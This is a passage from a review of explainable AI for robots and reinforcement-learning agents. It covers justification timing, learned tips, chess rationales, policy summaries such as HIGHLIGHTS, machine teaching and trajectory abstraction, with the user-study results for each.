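| Arrows | 253 | 8.59 | 1.32 |
| Heatmap | 297 | 10.41 | 2.16 |
| Both | 237 | 8.74 | 2.52 |

Participants finished significantly faster with the heatmap and arrows together than with the heatmap alone. But the combined round always came last, so part of its advantage may come from practice. The order of the other two rounds varied, so comparing them is fairer. Participants moved faster with the arrows but trusted the heatmap more.

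Players followed the drone's advice in 83% of moves when they saw only arrows and 78% when they also saw probabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among players who saw only arrows, those who followed the advice more often needed fewer moves. This relationship did not appear among players who also saw probabilities, perhaps because the probabilities gave them better reasons for ignoring an arrow.

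The arrows annoyed people most when they suddenly changed direction. The drone was responding sensibly to a new reading each time, but the player saw only that the guidance kept changing. Several participants said they wanted an explanation at those moments.

### Deciding when a reason is worth the interruption

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues took up that request in their 2023 paper, *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*. They wanted the robot to justify a recommendation only when the person would find it surprising, since people soon stop paying attention to constant explanations. Their method uses value of information, a theory for weighing the benefit of information against the burden of getting or giving it.

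The robot measures two kinds of surprise. One is D, the difference between the reward it expects from its recommended path and the reward the person expects from her own. The other is T, which measures how far the two paths diverge:

T = Σ γᵈ

The sum runs over every square that is on only one of the two paths. Here d is the distance from the person to that square, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, a square one step away adds 0.5 to T and a square four steps away adds about 0.06, so a change to her next move counts for much more than a change further along.

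The value of a justification is the largest of a multiple of D, a multiple of T, and a weighted sum of the two. The robot speaks if this value exceeds the penalty for interrupting, which designers set for each task.

The robot can't observe the person's plan, so it assumes she still intends to follow the last path it recommended. In practice, it measures how much its own advice has changed. A player who has ignored the drones for 10 turns may not be surprised by the new path, or may have been puzzled by the old one from the start.

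To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed 10 graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction videos of a treasure hunt in which drones recommended paths to a player. Each video lasted 21 turns, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at various moments. The average rating was 2.34 when justifications came every turn, 2.74 when they came every fourth turn, and 4.16 when the robot used the value rule. The students watched rather than played and knew far more about robots than most users would, but the last two schedules each produced five justifications, so comparing them is a fair test of timing.

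### The reasons people follow and the reasons they trust

Luebbers and colleagues then varied the content of the justification. It could describe the results of following the advice (policy-based) or the evidence behind it (environment-based). Each kind could be narrow or broad, which they call local and global, but all four types explain a single recommendation, not a whole policy.

| | Narrow | Broad |
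| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-based | Average number of moves to the next treasure on the new path and the old one | Average number of treasures the player would find overall on each path |
| Environment-based | Old and new probabilities of treasure at the two paths' destinations | The same probabilities, with a heatmap of the whole maze |

The analysis covers the games of 91 people recruited online, each of whom saw one of the four types of justification or none. Players had 60 turns per round to look for 25 treasures in a maze. The trust and clarity scores, on a seven-point scale, come from the 80 players whose survey answers were usable.

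| Measure | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Clarity and usefulness of justifications | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

Policy-based justifications led to significantly more compliance, more treasure and faster moves than either alternative. Yet players trusted these drones the least, significantly less than drones that showed their evidence, and found their justifications less clear. This complicates Tabrez's interpretation of the Sudoku study, that people follow a robot's corrections because being given a reason makes them trust it. On the turns when a justification appeared, neither kind produced significantly more compliance than no justification, so the extra compliance seems to have come from the rest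 of the game.

A statement such as "the new path will take four moves to find a treasure, and the old one nine" gives a player little to question, because she can't see where the numbers come from. Environment-based justifications took longer to read and left more room for disagreement. As a result, players found less treasure, because the drones were good at the task. Luebbers and colleagues warn that with poor drones, the more persuasive justifications would probably have made players do worse.

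They recommend policy-based reasons when the robot is much more competent than the person or she has to decide quickly, and environment-based reasons when the robot is weak or the person has expertise. This is sensible if the robot can judge its own competence. A robot that is confident and wrong would give policy-based reasons, the more persuasive kind, when the person most needed to see the evidence. The study did not include bad advice, so it did not test this case. The same worry applies to SPEAR, which chooses its words well only if the robot is right about both the fires and the person's plan.

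### Tips from a learned policy

In both the Minesweeper and treasure games, the robot had information the player couldn't see. The Sudoku players could see the whole board and mainly needed advice on how to play, which RARE can't give. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) presents a way to find such advice automatically and tests it on far more people.

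The method uses records of how people play and the Q-values of the best policy. A candidate tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". For each candidate, the program goes through the recorded decisions, replaces the player's action with the tip's wherever the condition holds, and adds up the Q-values. It then selects the tip with the highest total. Suppose one tip would change 50 recorded decisions and save a tenth of a minute each time, while another would change only 10 but save two minutes each time. The first saves 5 minutes in total and the second saves 20, so the program picks the second.

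This calculation assumes that players who follow the tip will still face much the same situations as before. Bastani and colleagues say this was roughly true in their data, and the assumption lets them avoid running an experiment for every candidate tip.

The test was a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to complete four burger orders as quickly as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, and the chef, sous-chef and server do these jobs at different speeds. Leaving a worker idle is sometimes better than giving them a job they do slowly, but this is hard to see without planning ahead.

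In the first version of the game, players had all three workers for three rounds. In the second, they lost the chef after two rounds and played four more without him. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,317 people to groups in the first version and 1,011 in the second. One group received no tip about the kitchen it was tested on. The others received the program's tip, the tip that earlier players most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler program that looked for frequent differences from the best policy without considering how much they mattered.

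With a full kitchen, the program's tip was "Chef should never plate." Players who saw it finished the last round in an average of 22.5 time steps, where the best possible was 20. They did significantly better than every other group, and 35% of them finished in 20 steps, compared with 24% of players without a tip.

The effect was clearer when the chef left. The program's tip was now "Server should cook twice", which sounds wrong because the server cooks slowly. Players who saw it averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, and 19% reached the best possible score of 34, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that players with the program's tip reached in their first.

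Earlier players had recommended "Server should cook once." People followed this plausible advice more readily than the program's tip, but the best strategy requires the server to cook twice. Players without any tip also tended to have the server cook once, so the advice mostly confirmed what people would have done anyway. Even a tip that is part of the best strategy can make people slower than having no tip. The simpler program's tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", had this effect, probably because it concerned the end of the game, when little time was left to save.

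The tips came without reasons, and many players ignored the program's tip until their own approach had failed. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Players who saw the tip also became more likely to have the server chop once, another part of the best strategy that no tip had mentioned. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned more than the tip told them. But the other good moves may be easier to find once the server is cooking twice. The tip also stayed on the screen in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have played after it was gone.

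### Chess advice that outlasts the adviser

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, studied how people performed after the explanations stopped. They used chess endgames with at most 12 pieces and took their explanations from Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than almost any human. The version of Stockfish in this study scores positions with a weighted sum of over 100 factors, such as how many legal moves a player has or how exposed the king is, and is not a reinforcement-learning policy.

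Das and Chernova's program takes the move Stockfish recommends and finds the factors that contribute most to the move's score. Since the factors have different scales, it first standardizes each one, using averages from 120 random positions. It then puts the top few factors into sentences, worded positively for a good move and negatively for a bad one. A player sees the sentences with the recommended move and can accept it or choose another. This is easier than explaining most learned policies, because the scoring formula already has named parts. A neural network that outputs only Q-values has no such parts for the program to put into sentences.

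One version of the program used only Stockfish's factors. The other added knowledge from human experts, including whether a move leads to checkmate, which the default scoring formula did not treat as a separate factor. In a study lasting several days, people who received the second version improved significantly more than two comparison groups that received no rationales, both in how often they won and in how their moves ranked against the alternatives.

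The expert version is accurate about chess but not entirely faithful to Stockfish, because some of its reasons come from outside the scoring formula. A player who learns that a move leads to checkmate has still learned something true that she can use in other games, even if the program's calculation didn't include that reason. SPEAR's inaccuracy is different, because a person who hears that a whole hallway is burning is misinformed about the building. An explanation that misdescribes the coach may do little harm in coaching, but it would matter much more to someone trying to find out why the program had made a mistake.

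### When the robot needs to be coached

All these methods assume that the machine understands the task better than the person does. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), the robot is the one that needs help.

A person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding it through the movement several times. She always keeps the cup upright, but the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have had too much else to think about. The paper models the probability of a movement τ as

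P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the value of θᵢ makes no difference to the result, so the robot can't learn it from those demonstrations.

The robot looks for features that vary more than they should across the demonstrations. Since some features naturally vary more than others, it compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or didn't try to control it. It then picks the feature the person most likely didn't try to control, names it in a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high attention value and the others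 low ones. It does the opposite for the original demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a Franka arm, a common research robot. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment (unguided), after carrying the cup along the path it currently rated best (rollout), or after naming the uncertain feature (explanation). In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The uncertain feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

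| Condition | Change in normalized reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation condition improved what the robot learned, and it did significantly better than the other two. Workload and preference did not differ significantly between conditions. Some people liked seeing a complete movement they could correct, while others preferred a direct statement of what to work on.

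The improvement depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. The table's results use the special attention values only in the explanation condition, because that was the only condition in which the robot had asked people to concentrate on one feature. Without those values, the explanation condition also made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied them in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A robot that assumed people were attending to the right feature, without asking them to, might therefore do almost as well, though a real difference could have gone undetected with only 12 participants.

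The explanation did change what people paid attention to. Most said they had concentrated on the feature the robot named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. Their demonstrations also became less consistent on the features the robot had not mentioned. A wrong explanation could therefore draw attention away from the feature that needs work. The study could not measure that risk because its design ensured that the robot always named the right feature.

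The researchers also told participants in advance that all four goals mattered: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and staying away from electronics and from people. Outside the laboratory, a person might not care how close the arm comes to a laptop, and asking her to demonstrate that goal would waste her time. The paper suggests that the robot could first ask her whether the goal matters.

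## Choosing which examples of behaviour to show

Most of the methods described so far depend on phrases that people have written in advance. A robot that shows its behaviour doesn't need these phrases, and it can rely on a skill people already have. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people naturally infer what others believe and want by watching what they do. They argue that a list of numerical rewards would be harder to use than demonstrations, because a person would still have to work out what behaviour the numbers lead to.

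Watching a robot until something revealing happens can take a long time. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that suddenly brakes to merge behind another vehicle instead of speeding up to get in front. A passenger who knows the car is cautious will expect this, but a newcomer may be frightened. An hour on an empty motorway wouldn't have prepared the newcomer, because cautious and aggressive cars both stay in lane and drive at the speed limit there.

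A policy summary saves time by showing a small set of chosen states or clips. Some researchers choose the moments when the agent's decision matters most. Others predict what a viewer will infer from each example and choose the ones that bring her estimate of the agent's reward function closest to the true one.

### Moments when the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm of that name, which picks clips by the importance of the states in them. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the measure of importance as

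I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in state s. The table shows this gap for three invented states of a delivery robot.

| State | Move on | Wait | Turn back | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of a staircase | 0 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| Halfway through a closing door | 82 | 22 | 19 | 63 |
| Empty corridor | 80 | 79 | 76 | 4 |

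The staircase ranks first because moving on would end the delivery. The corridor ranks last, even though the robot expects more reward there (80) than at the staircase (71), because the measure reflects how much depends on the robot's choice of action.

The algorithm runs the agent and keeps a fixed number of clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the algorithm replaces that one with the new state. It also keeps the states around each chosen one, so the viewer sees what led up to the decision and what followed.

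If the robot passes several staircases, clips of them could fill the summary. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and can replace only that state. A second staircase with an importance of 75 would replace the first, but the clip of the door would stay.

Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities more accurately from these summaries than from baseline ones, and more accurately still from the variant. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the participants watched three agents with different amounts of training play Pacman, a game in which a character eats food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The result shows that clips help people rank agents by skill, an easier task than predicting what one agent will do next.

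The Q-values are the agent's own estimates and can be wrong. If the robot never learned that stairs are dangerous, its three Q-values at the top of the staircase will be close together, so the summary will leave out the clip that would most alarm a viewer.

### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tried to make such gaps in an agent's knowledge useful to the viewer. They call a state critical if the best action in it is much better than the average one:

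max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The designer sets the threshold t. In the table above, this difference is 41 for the closing door and 24 for the staircase, so their order is reversed. Two of the three actions at the staircase are safe, while only one works at the door.

If an agent has no Q-values, the method can look for states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works best if training rewarded the agent for acting randomly whenever its choice made little difference. An agent trained only to earn reward may always pick the same action in a given state, so every state would look critical.

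The viewer compares the agent's critical states with her own idea of what matters. If a self-driving car's list of critical states includes stopping for an empty crosswalk, she might decide not to ride in it. If the list includes pedestrians on crosswalks but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere, she might accept the car but be ready to take control when someone steps into the road.

Noticing what a set of examples leaves out turned out to be difficult. In a study with 72 people, Huang and colleagues put together sets of critical states for an agent that plays Pong, a simple game of table tennis. Participants trusted the agent significantly less if they saw it take a wrong action, but their trust did not fall significantly when the set left out an important situation or included an unimportant one.

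A second study used two neural networks that steered a simulated car along a busy road. One crashed about once in 700 time steps and the other once in 640, so their crash rates were similar, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. To choose what to show, the researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded states, sorted them into ten groups by similarity and showed the most critical state in each group. Of the 60 participants, one group saw these states, another watched a one-minute drive and a third saw random states.

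Participants then said whether they would take control in various traffic situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse network than from the better one. They were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either network. The worse network failed in at least two of the test situations, so some of them may have trusted it too much.

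### Doorways instead of emergencies

The delivery robot has to choose carefully at the top of a staircase, but it isn't trying to get there. Since an important state may not be a goal, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) looks for intermediate goals, which it calls strategic states.

Their method first measures how far apart states are under the agent's policy. The distance for each step is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent makes that step. Two likely steps can therefore count as shorter than one less likely step. For example, two steps with a probability of 0.9 each total about 0.21, while a single step with a probability of 0.5 has a distance of about 0.69.

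The method then sorts the states into groups called meta-states. It favours groups whose states the agent is likely to travel between, and which include the states that many of the group's routes out pass through. Within each meta-state, it picks the strategic states by favouring those that lie on many routes out but are far from one another.

In a test on a grid of four rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost perfectly, although the method had no map of them. The strategic states were the doors. In the rooms next to the one with the goal, the method gave the highest rank to the door straight into the goal room. A viewer can use this to predict where the agent is heading from anywhere in a room, which she might not be able to do from a clip of one risky moment.

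Larger tasks have too many states to group all at once, so the method groups only those within a few moves of the current state. The limit was eight moves in a small version of Pacman. Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, then asked people to tell which agent an explanation described. They compared their explanations with pictures of rules from a decision tree that grouped states by action.

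The analysis covered 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds, who identified the agent significantly more often from the strategic states. They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the decision-tree explanations. The study did not include HIGHLIGHTS clips, so it doesn't show whether intermediate goals are more useful than important moments.

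### Ruling out wrong ideas about the reward

Unlike these methods, machine teaching takes into account what the viewer already believes. It involves finding the smallest set of examples from which a particular kind of learner can work out a concept. Here the concept is the agent's reward function, and researchers assume that people infer it from the agent's behaviour through something like inverse reinforcement learning. RARE makes a similar inference, but about a person rather than a robot.

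*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the example of a robot that delivers packages across muddy ground. Each action reduces the robot's reward by 1, and crossing mud reduces it by a further 3. The viewer knows that both reduce the reward, but not by how much. The next table shows what she should expect the robot to do under three possible beliefs about these amounts.

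| She believes mud costs as much as | If avoiding it takes two extra actions | If avoiding it takes four extra actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 action | Drives through | Drives through |
| 3 actions | Goes round | Drives through |
| 5 actions | Goes round | Goes round |

The robot first takes a two-action detour, which rules out the belief in the top row. It then drives through mud instead of taking a four-action detour. This rules out the belief in the bottom row, so only the correct belief is left.

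In general, a demonstration rules out every set of reward weights w that doesn't satisfy

w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0

where μ counts how much of each feature the robot's route includes and μ′ does the same for an alternative route. In the first demonstration, the robot crosses one patch of mud fewer than the alternative and takes two more actions, so

−w(mud) + 2w(action) ≥ 0

With an action worth −1, mud must be worth −2 or less. The second demonstration shows that it must be worth at least −4.

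The best demonstration to show depends on which alternative route the viewer has in mind. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's route with routes that differ by one action and then follow the robot's policy. This can produce an alternative that goes round some mud and then through it later, which no consistent reward function would favour. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to expect a complete detour. Lee and colleagues therefore sampled reward functions the viewer might believe in, simulated the route each would predict, and chose the demonstration that ruled out the largest share of the reward functions the viewer might still believe in.

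People also don't infer rewards exactly. In the 2017 study of self-driving cars, Huang and colleagues found that an ideal reasoner would need only one example, because each reward function they considered led to a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of imprecise viewers. The most successful model assumed that viewers reject a reward function only if its best path is visibly far from the one they saw.

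Participants then picked the car's path out of four options in new traffic situations. Those taught with this model did significantly better than those taught with the exact one, but not significantly better than people who had seen random situations. The researchers noticed that people who had only seen the car merge in front of others tended to think it always would, and did worse than if they had seen no merging at all.

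The researchers then added examples until every driving strategy appeared at least once. With this change, the teaching method beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Random examples that covered every strategy were not significantly better than the original random ones, which suggests that both the coverage and the model of the viewer helped.

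### Lessons that get harder

Teachers usually start with something simple, and Lee and colleagues tried this in 2022. They first taught the trade-off between mud and actions, then the one between recharging and actions, and then all three together. Within each stage, they chose the examples that differed most from what the viewer was likely to expect.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 216 people in three games, with coloured shapes instead of mud and batteries so that nobody could guess the rewards from the pictures. Introducing the features gradually made no significant difference. Choosing surprising examples raised the share of correct predictions on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. The surprising examples also took more mental effort to follow. They suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what people expected.

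The study produced a useful way to predict how hard a test will be. The program takes the reward functions the viewer might believe in and counts how many would lead her to the right answer. If only a few would, it rates the test as hard. Participants correctly answered 86% of the tests rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard.

The 2024 method tests the viewer during the lessons as well as after them. It represents the viewer's possible beliefs as a set of weighted guesses about the reward function. Each demonstration lowers the weight of guesses that don't fit it, with larger reductions for worse fits. The method doesn't remove these guesses straight away, because the viewer may not have understood what the demonstration was meant to show.

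After each lesson, the viewer predicts the robot's route in a new layout. If she predicts a route through mud that the robot would have avoided, the program shows her the right route and gives more weight to the guesses that fit her mistake. It then picks another demonstration aimed at that mistake and tests her again. If she still gets it wrong, the program keeps testing her, with feedback, until she gets one right, and only then starts the next lesson.

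Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and compared this full loop with demonstrations alone and with a version that gave tests and feedback but no further help. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a person's predicted route would earn than the best route.

| Teaching | Average regret |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.24 |

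The full loop significantly reduced regret, by 43% compared with demonstrations alone, although the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two games. The middle version did not differ significantly from either of the others. In the harder game, people found the middle version less usable than demonstrations alone, perhaps because it pointed out their mistakes without giving them enough help to correct them.

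Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the three kinds of teaching. A designer who only asked people whether they understood the robot would have missed the improvement.

Participants in both studies were told in advance which features carried rewards or penalties, so machine teaching still requires some shared concepts. Somebody has to tell the viewer that mud matters, or at least make sure she considers it.

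### Learning from the robot's mistakes

All these demonstrations show the robot behaving as well as it can. In mathematics lessons, pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer often remember the method better. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested whether wrong examples also help people learn robot policies.

Narayan used two games, one with a taxi that collects and delivers a package and one with a robot that can ride a skateboard. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, but the tests between demonstrations differed by group. A control group predicted the robot's route. A second group did the same and explained its reasoning in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes people often made in earlier research by Lee and colleagues.

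Thirty of the 39 participants came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The control group gave fewer correct answers the second time, while the other two groups gave more. Narayan takes this as a sign that written explanations and wrong examples help people remember a policy, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret). The results did not support any of the study's six hypotheses.

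The groups were also very small by the second test. Dropouts had reduced the explanation group from 13 people to eight and the control group from 14 to 12, while the wrong-example group had 10. If the people who found the task hardest left, the explanation group would look better than it was. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

The written answers are more informative. Two coders sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they contained and agreed on 78% of those they both read. Narayan then classed each of the 25 people who had written explanations by the kind of reasoning they used most.

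| Learning style | What the person mostly wrote about | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring rewards | Costs, benefits and trade-offs | 15 |
| Procedural | The task or its instructions | 4 |
| Understanding | How confident or confused they felt | 3 |
| Imitation | Copying earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | None of these | 1 |

This gives some support to machine teaching's assumption that viewers try to infer rewards. People in that group also generally predicted the robot's routes better than the others. But the lessons were designed to teach trade-offs, which may have encouraged people to write about them. The other groups are also too small for a reliable comparison. Being good at such puzzles may also lead people both to reason about rewards and to predict well, in which case teaching others to reason that way might not help.

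### What a highlights reel leaves out

A summary of important moments can mislead people about ordinary behaviour. Someone who works in the same corridor as a delivery robot may learn from clips that it avoids stairs and gets through closing doors. She still won't know which side of the corridor it keeps to, even though that affects her every day.

The clips can also hide differences in ability. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in important states even if one is much better overall. HIGHLIGHTS scores one choice at a time, so it misses small losses that add up. If a robot wastes 2 points in each of 40 corridor states, it loses 80 in total, more than it would by falling down the stairs, yet none of those states would rank high enough to appear in a short summary.

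Huang and colleagues defend showing only critical states by arguing that a user doesn't need to know what a robot does when every action leads to much the same result. Their driving study supports this for decisions about trust, since people who saw random states rated the two networks about equally. The argument is weaker for a co-worker, who needs to know which side the robot will pass her on, even though either side may suit the robot equally well.

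Other responses change what goes into the summary. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* selects clips using more criteria than the gap between Q-values, so that they show an agent's limitations as well as its strengths. *I Don't Think So* proposes showing where two agents disagree, which suits someone choosing between them. Huang and colleagues suggest working out how a viewer generalizes from the critical states, then adding other states, critical or not, to correct any wrong generalizations. Captions with the frequency of each kind of situation would also help, because a viewer can't tell from a clip whether the situation is common or rare.

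Viewers of clips also have to guess why the agent acted as it did. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with a breakdown of the reward the agent expects. This could show a viewer whether the delivery robot turned back from the stairs because it might be damaged or because the lift was quicker.

*From Actions to Words* summarises a policy in writing instead of clips, and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. A sentence such as "it keeps to the left except near the lifts" can describe a pattern that no single clip contains. It can also be false, whereas a clip always shows something the agent did, even if that behaviour is unrepresentative. Viewers could check each sentence if it appeared next to a few clips, including some that the writer of the summary didn't use.

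## Compressing whole runs into a few pictures by trajectory abstraction

Clips are hard to compare because someone studying, say, six delivery robots has to remember each clip while watching the next. *Model-agnostic Trajectory Abstraction and Visualization Method for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a dissertation, argues that clips may work less well for several agents or long tasks because short-term visual memory is limited. It proposes trajectory abstraction, which compresses a whole run into a short chain of still pictures, one for each major state. A viewer can see all the pictures at once and compare runs side by side.

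The dissertation gives the example of pilots assessing an autonomous drone. A pilot can tell whether a manoeuvre is sensible, but she can't read charts of a neural network's inner values. An engineer may not understand her terms for what went wrong, but both of them can point at a picture. Takagi, Tabalba and Leigh's *State trajectory abstraction and visualization method for explainability in reinforcement learning* is also meant for users who know the task well but not machine learning.

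### Maps of everything an agent did

Researchers had already drawn maps of agents' runs, mostly for other researchers. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded 120,000 states from an agent playing Atari video games. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a Q-value for each action. For every state, they saved the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, just before the Q-values. They then used a technique called t-SNE to plot each list of numbers as a point on a flat map, generally placing similar lists close together. The map's axes have no meaning.

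The map alone is a cloud of dots, so Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs that extracted facts from each screen and coloured the dots by them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks, these facts included the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether there was an open tunnel through them. The colours showed the agent's plan, which was to dig a tunnel on the left, send the ball through it and keep the ball bouncing above the bricks for as long as possible. On the map, every path from the digging region to the next region passed through a single spot, which marked the moment the tunnel opened.

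The map also exposed faults. When few bricks remained, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern and hit nothing. One small cluster came from a bug in the game that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. Finding these faults required people who knew the game, had written the colouring programs and could click through individual screens.

Zahavy and colleagues then automated the grouping. They adapted k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest centre, so that it compares a short stretch of the run instead of a single point. The state at time t goes into group i if

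‖Xₜ − μᵢ‖² ≤ ‖Xₜ − μⱼ‖² for every group j

where Xₜ contains the state together with the w states before it and the w after it, and μᵢ is the centre of group i, repeated to match the length of Xₜ. A state therefore tends to join the same group as its neighbours in time. The researchers drew each group as the average of its screens and linked the groups with arrows, much as in a policy graph. They used between 15 and 25 groups, because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), a short companion paper, adds that a good model should be close to deterministic, since the agent's policy and the game both are.

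Groups can mix up separate journeys, as policy graphs can. In a maze in the main paper, the agent walks to a ball and returns by an overlapping route, so groups based on location alone don't show which way it is going. The researchers separated the two journeys by plotting states with the ball in a different area from states without it.

Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues (2020), in *Projection Path Explorer*, drew many runs on the same map, reasoning that some patterns appear only when paths can be compared. Their tool works for any series of decisions by people or machines. In one example, they compared two methods of solving a Rubik's cube. They described each state of the cube with 324 numbers, six for each of its 54 coloured squares, and drew the solutions of 100 scrambled cubes by each method. The paths started from widely scattered points and came together at checkpoints that both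 methods share. The more advanced method avoided the long sequences of turns that beginners need when the cube is almost solved.

They also warn that such a map is easy to misread. The distance between two cubes reflects how many squares differ in colour, so two neighbouring points may be many turns apart. A line between two points doesn't show how long the step took. Two paths with the same shape in different parts of the map may have little in common.

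Takagi and colleagues consider both tools too difficult for non-experts because each plots every state of a run, and the resulting lines are often complex. This judgement is plausible but not based on an experiment, and they note that neither team tested its tool with users.

### Turning each screen into a short vector

Takagi and colleagues' method reduces each image to a few numbers, groups the images, and draws one picture for each group.

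For the first step, they use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers, the vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. The encoder gives a range of likely values for each number instead of a single value. Their version, called a β-VAE, learns by minimizing

L = −E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

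The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder rebuilds the image badly. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's output for the image, and p(z) is a fixed reference, usually a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each number. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first departs from the second. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

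½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A number that the encoder doesn't use can stay at a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where this penalty is zero. If the encoder instead uses it to record the ball's position, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3. Recording the position is then worthwhile if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 2.3 when β is 1, or by more than 9.3 when β is 4.

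A β above 1 therefore pushes the encoder to use fewer numbers. Ideally, each number it uses stands for one separate feature of the image, such as how many bricks are left, and similar images get similar vectors. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some of the numbers have no clear meaning.

Compression can also remove details that matter. The ball in Breakout covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. With a high enough β, the decoder could draw the bricks and paddle clearly but the ball only faintly or not at all. A viewer would then miss the object that the agent is responding to.

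The method needs only the images, whereas Zahavy and colleagues' maps depend on the inner values of one particular network. The method can therefore put different kinds of agents on the same map. But two screens that look alike can call for different actions. Zahavy and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and surfaces for air. The submarine refills its oxygen if it surfaces with a diver on board, but loses a life if it surfaces without one. Only a few pixels show whether it has a diver, so a method that compares images may well group the two situations together.

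### Grouping the vectors and drawing the pictures

The second step uses ST-DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm for data that unfold over time. If enough vectors lie close to a given vector in both value and time, they form a group, and overlapping groups merge. Vectors with too few neighbours stay outside every group. Someone has to set the distances and the minimum number of neighbours, but not the number of groups.

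The method then passes the median vector of each group through the decoder, which turns it into a picture. These pictures are the major states, and joining them in time order gives the abstracted trajectory.

Suppose an overhead camera films a delivery robot that waits by a lift, goes to a storeroom and comes back. The encoder reduces each of 11 frames to one number, which happens to follow the robot's position in the corridor. A real encoder would use more than one number per frame.

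| Frames | What the camera sees | Encoder's values | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Robot by the lift | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | A |
| 4 | Robot in the corridor | 2.5 | None |
| 5–7 | Robot in the storeroom | 4.9, 5.0, 5.2 | B |
| 8 | Robot in the corridor | 2.6 | None |
| 9–11 | Robot by the lift | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | C |

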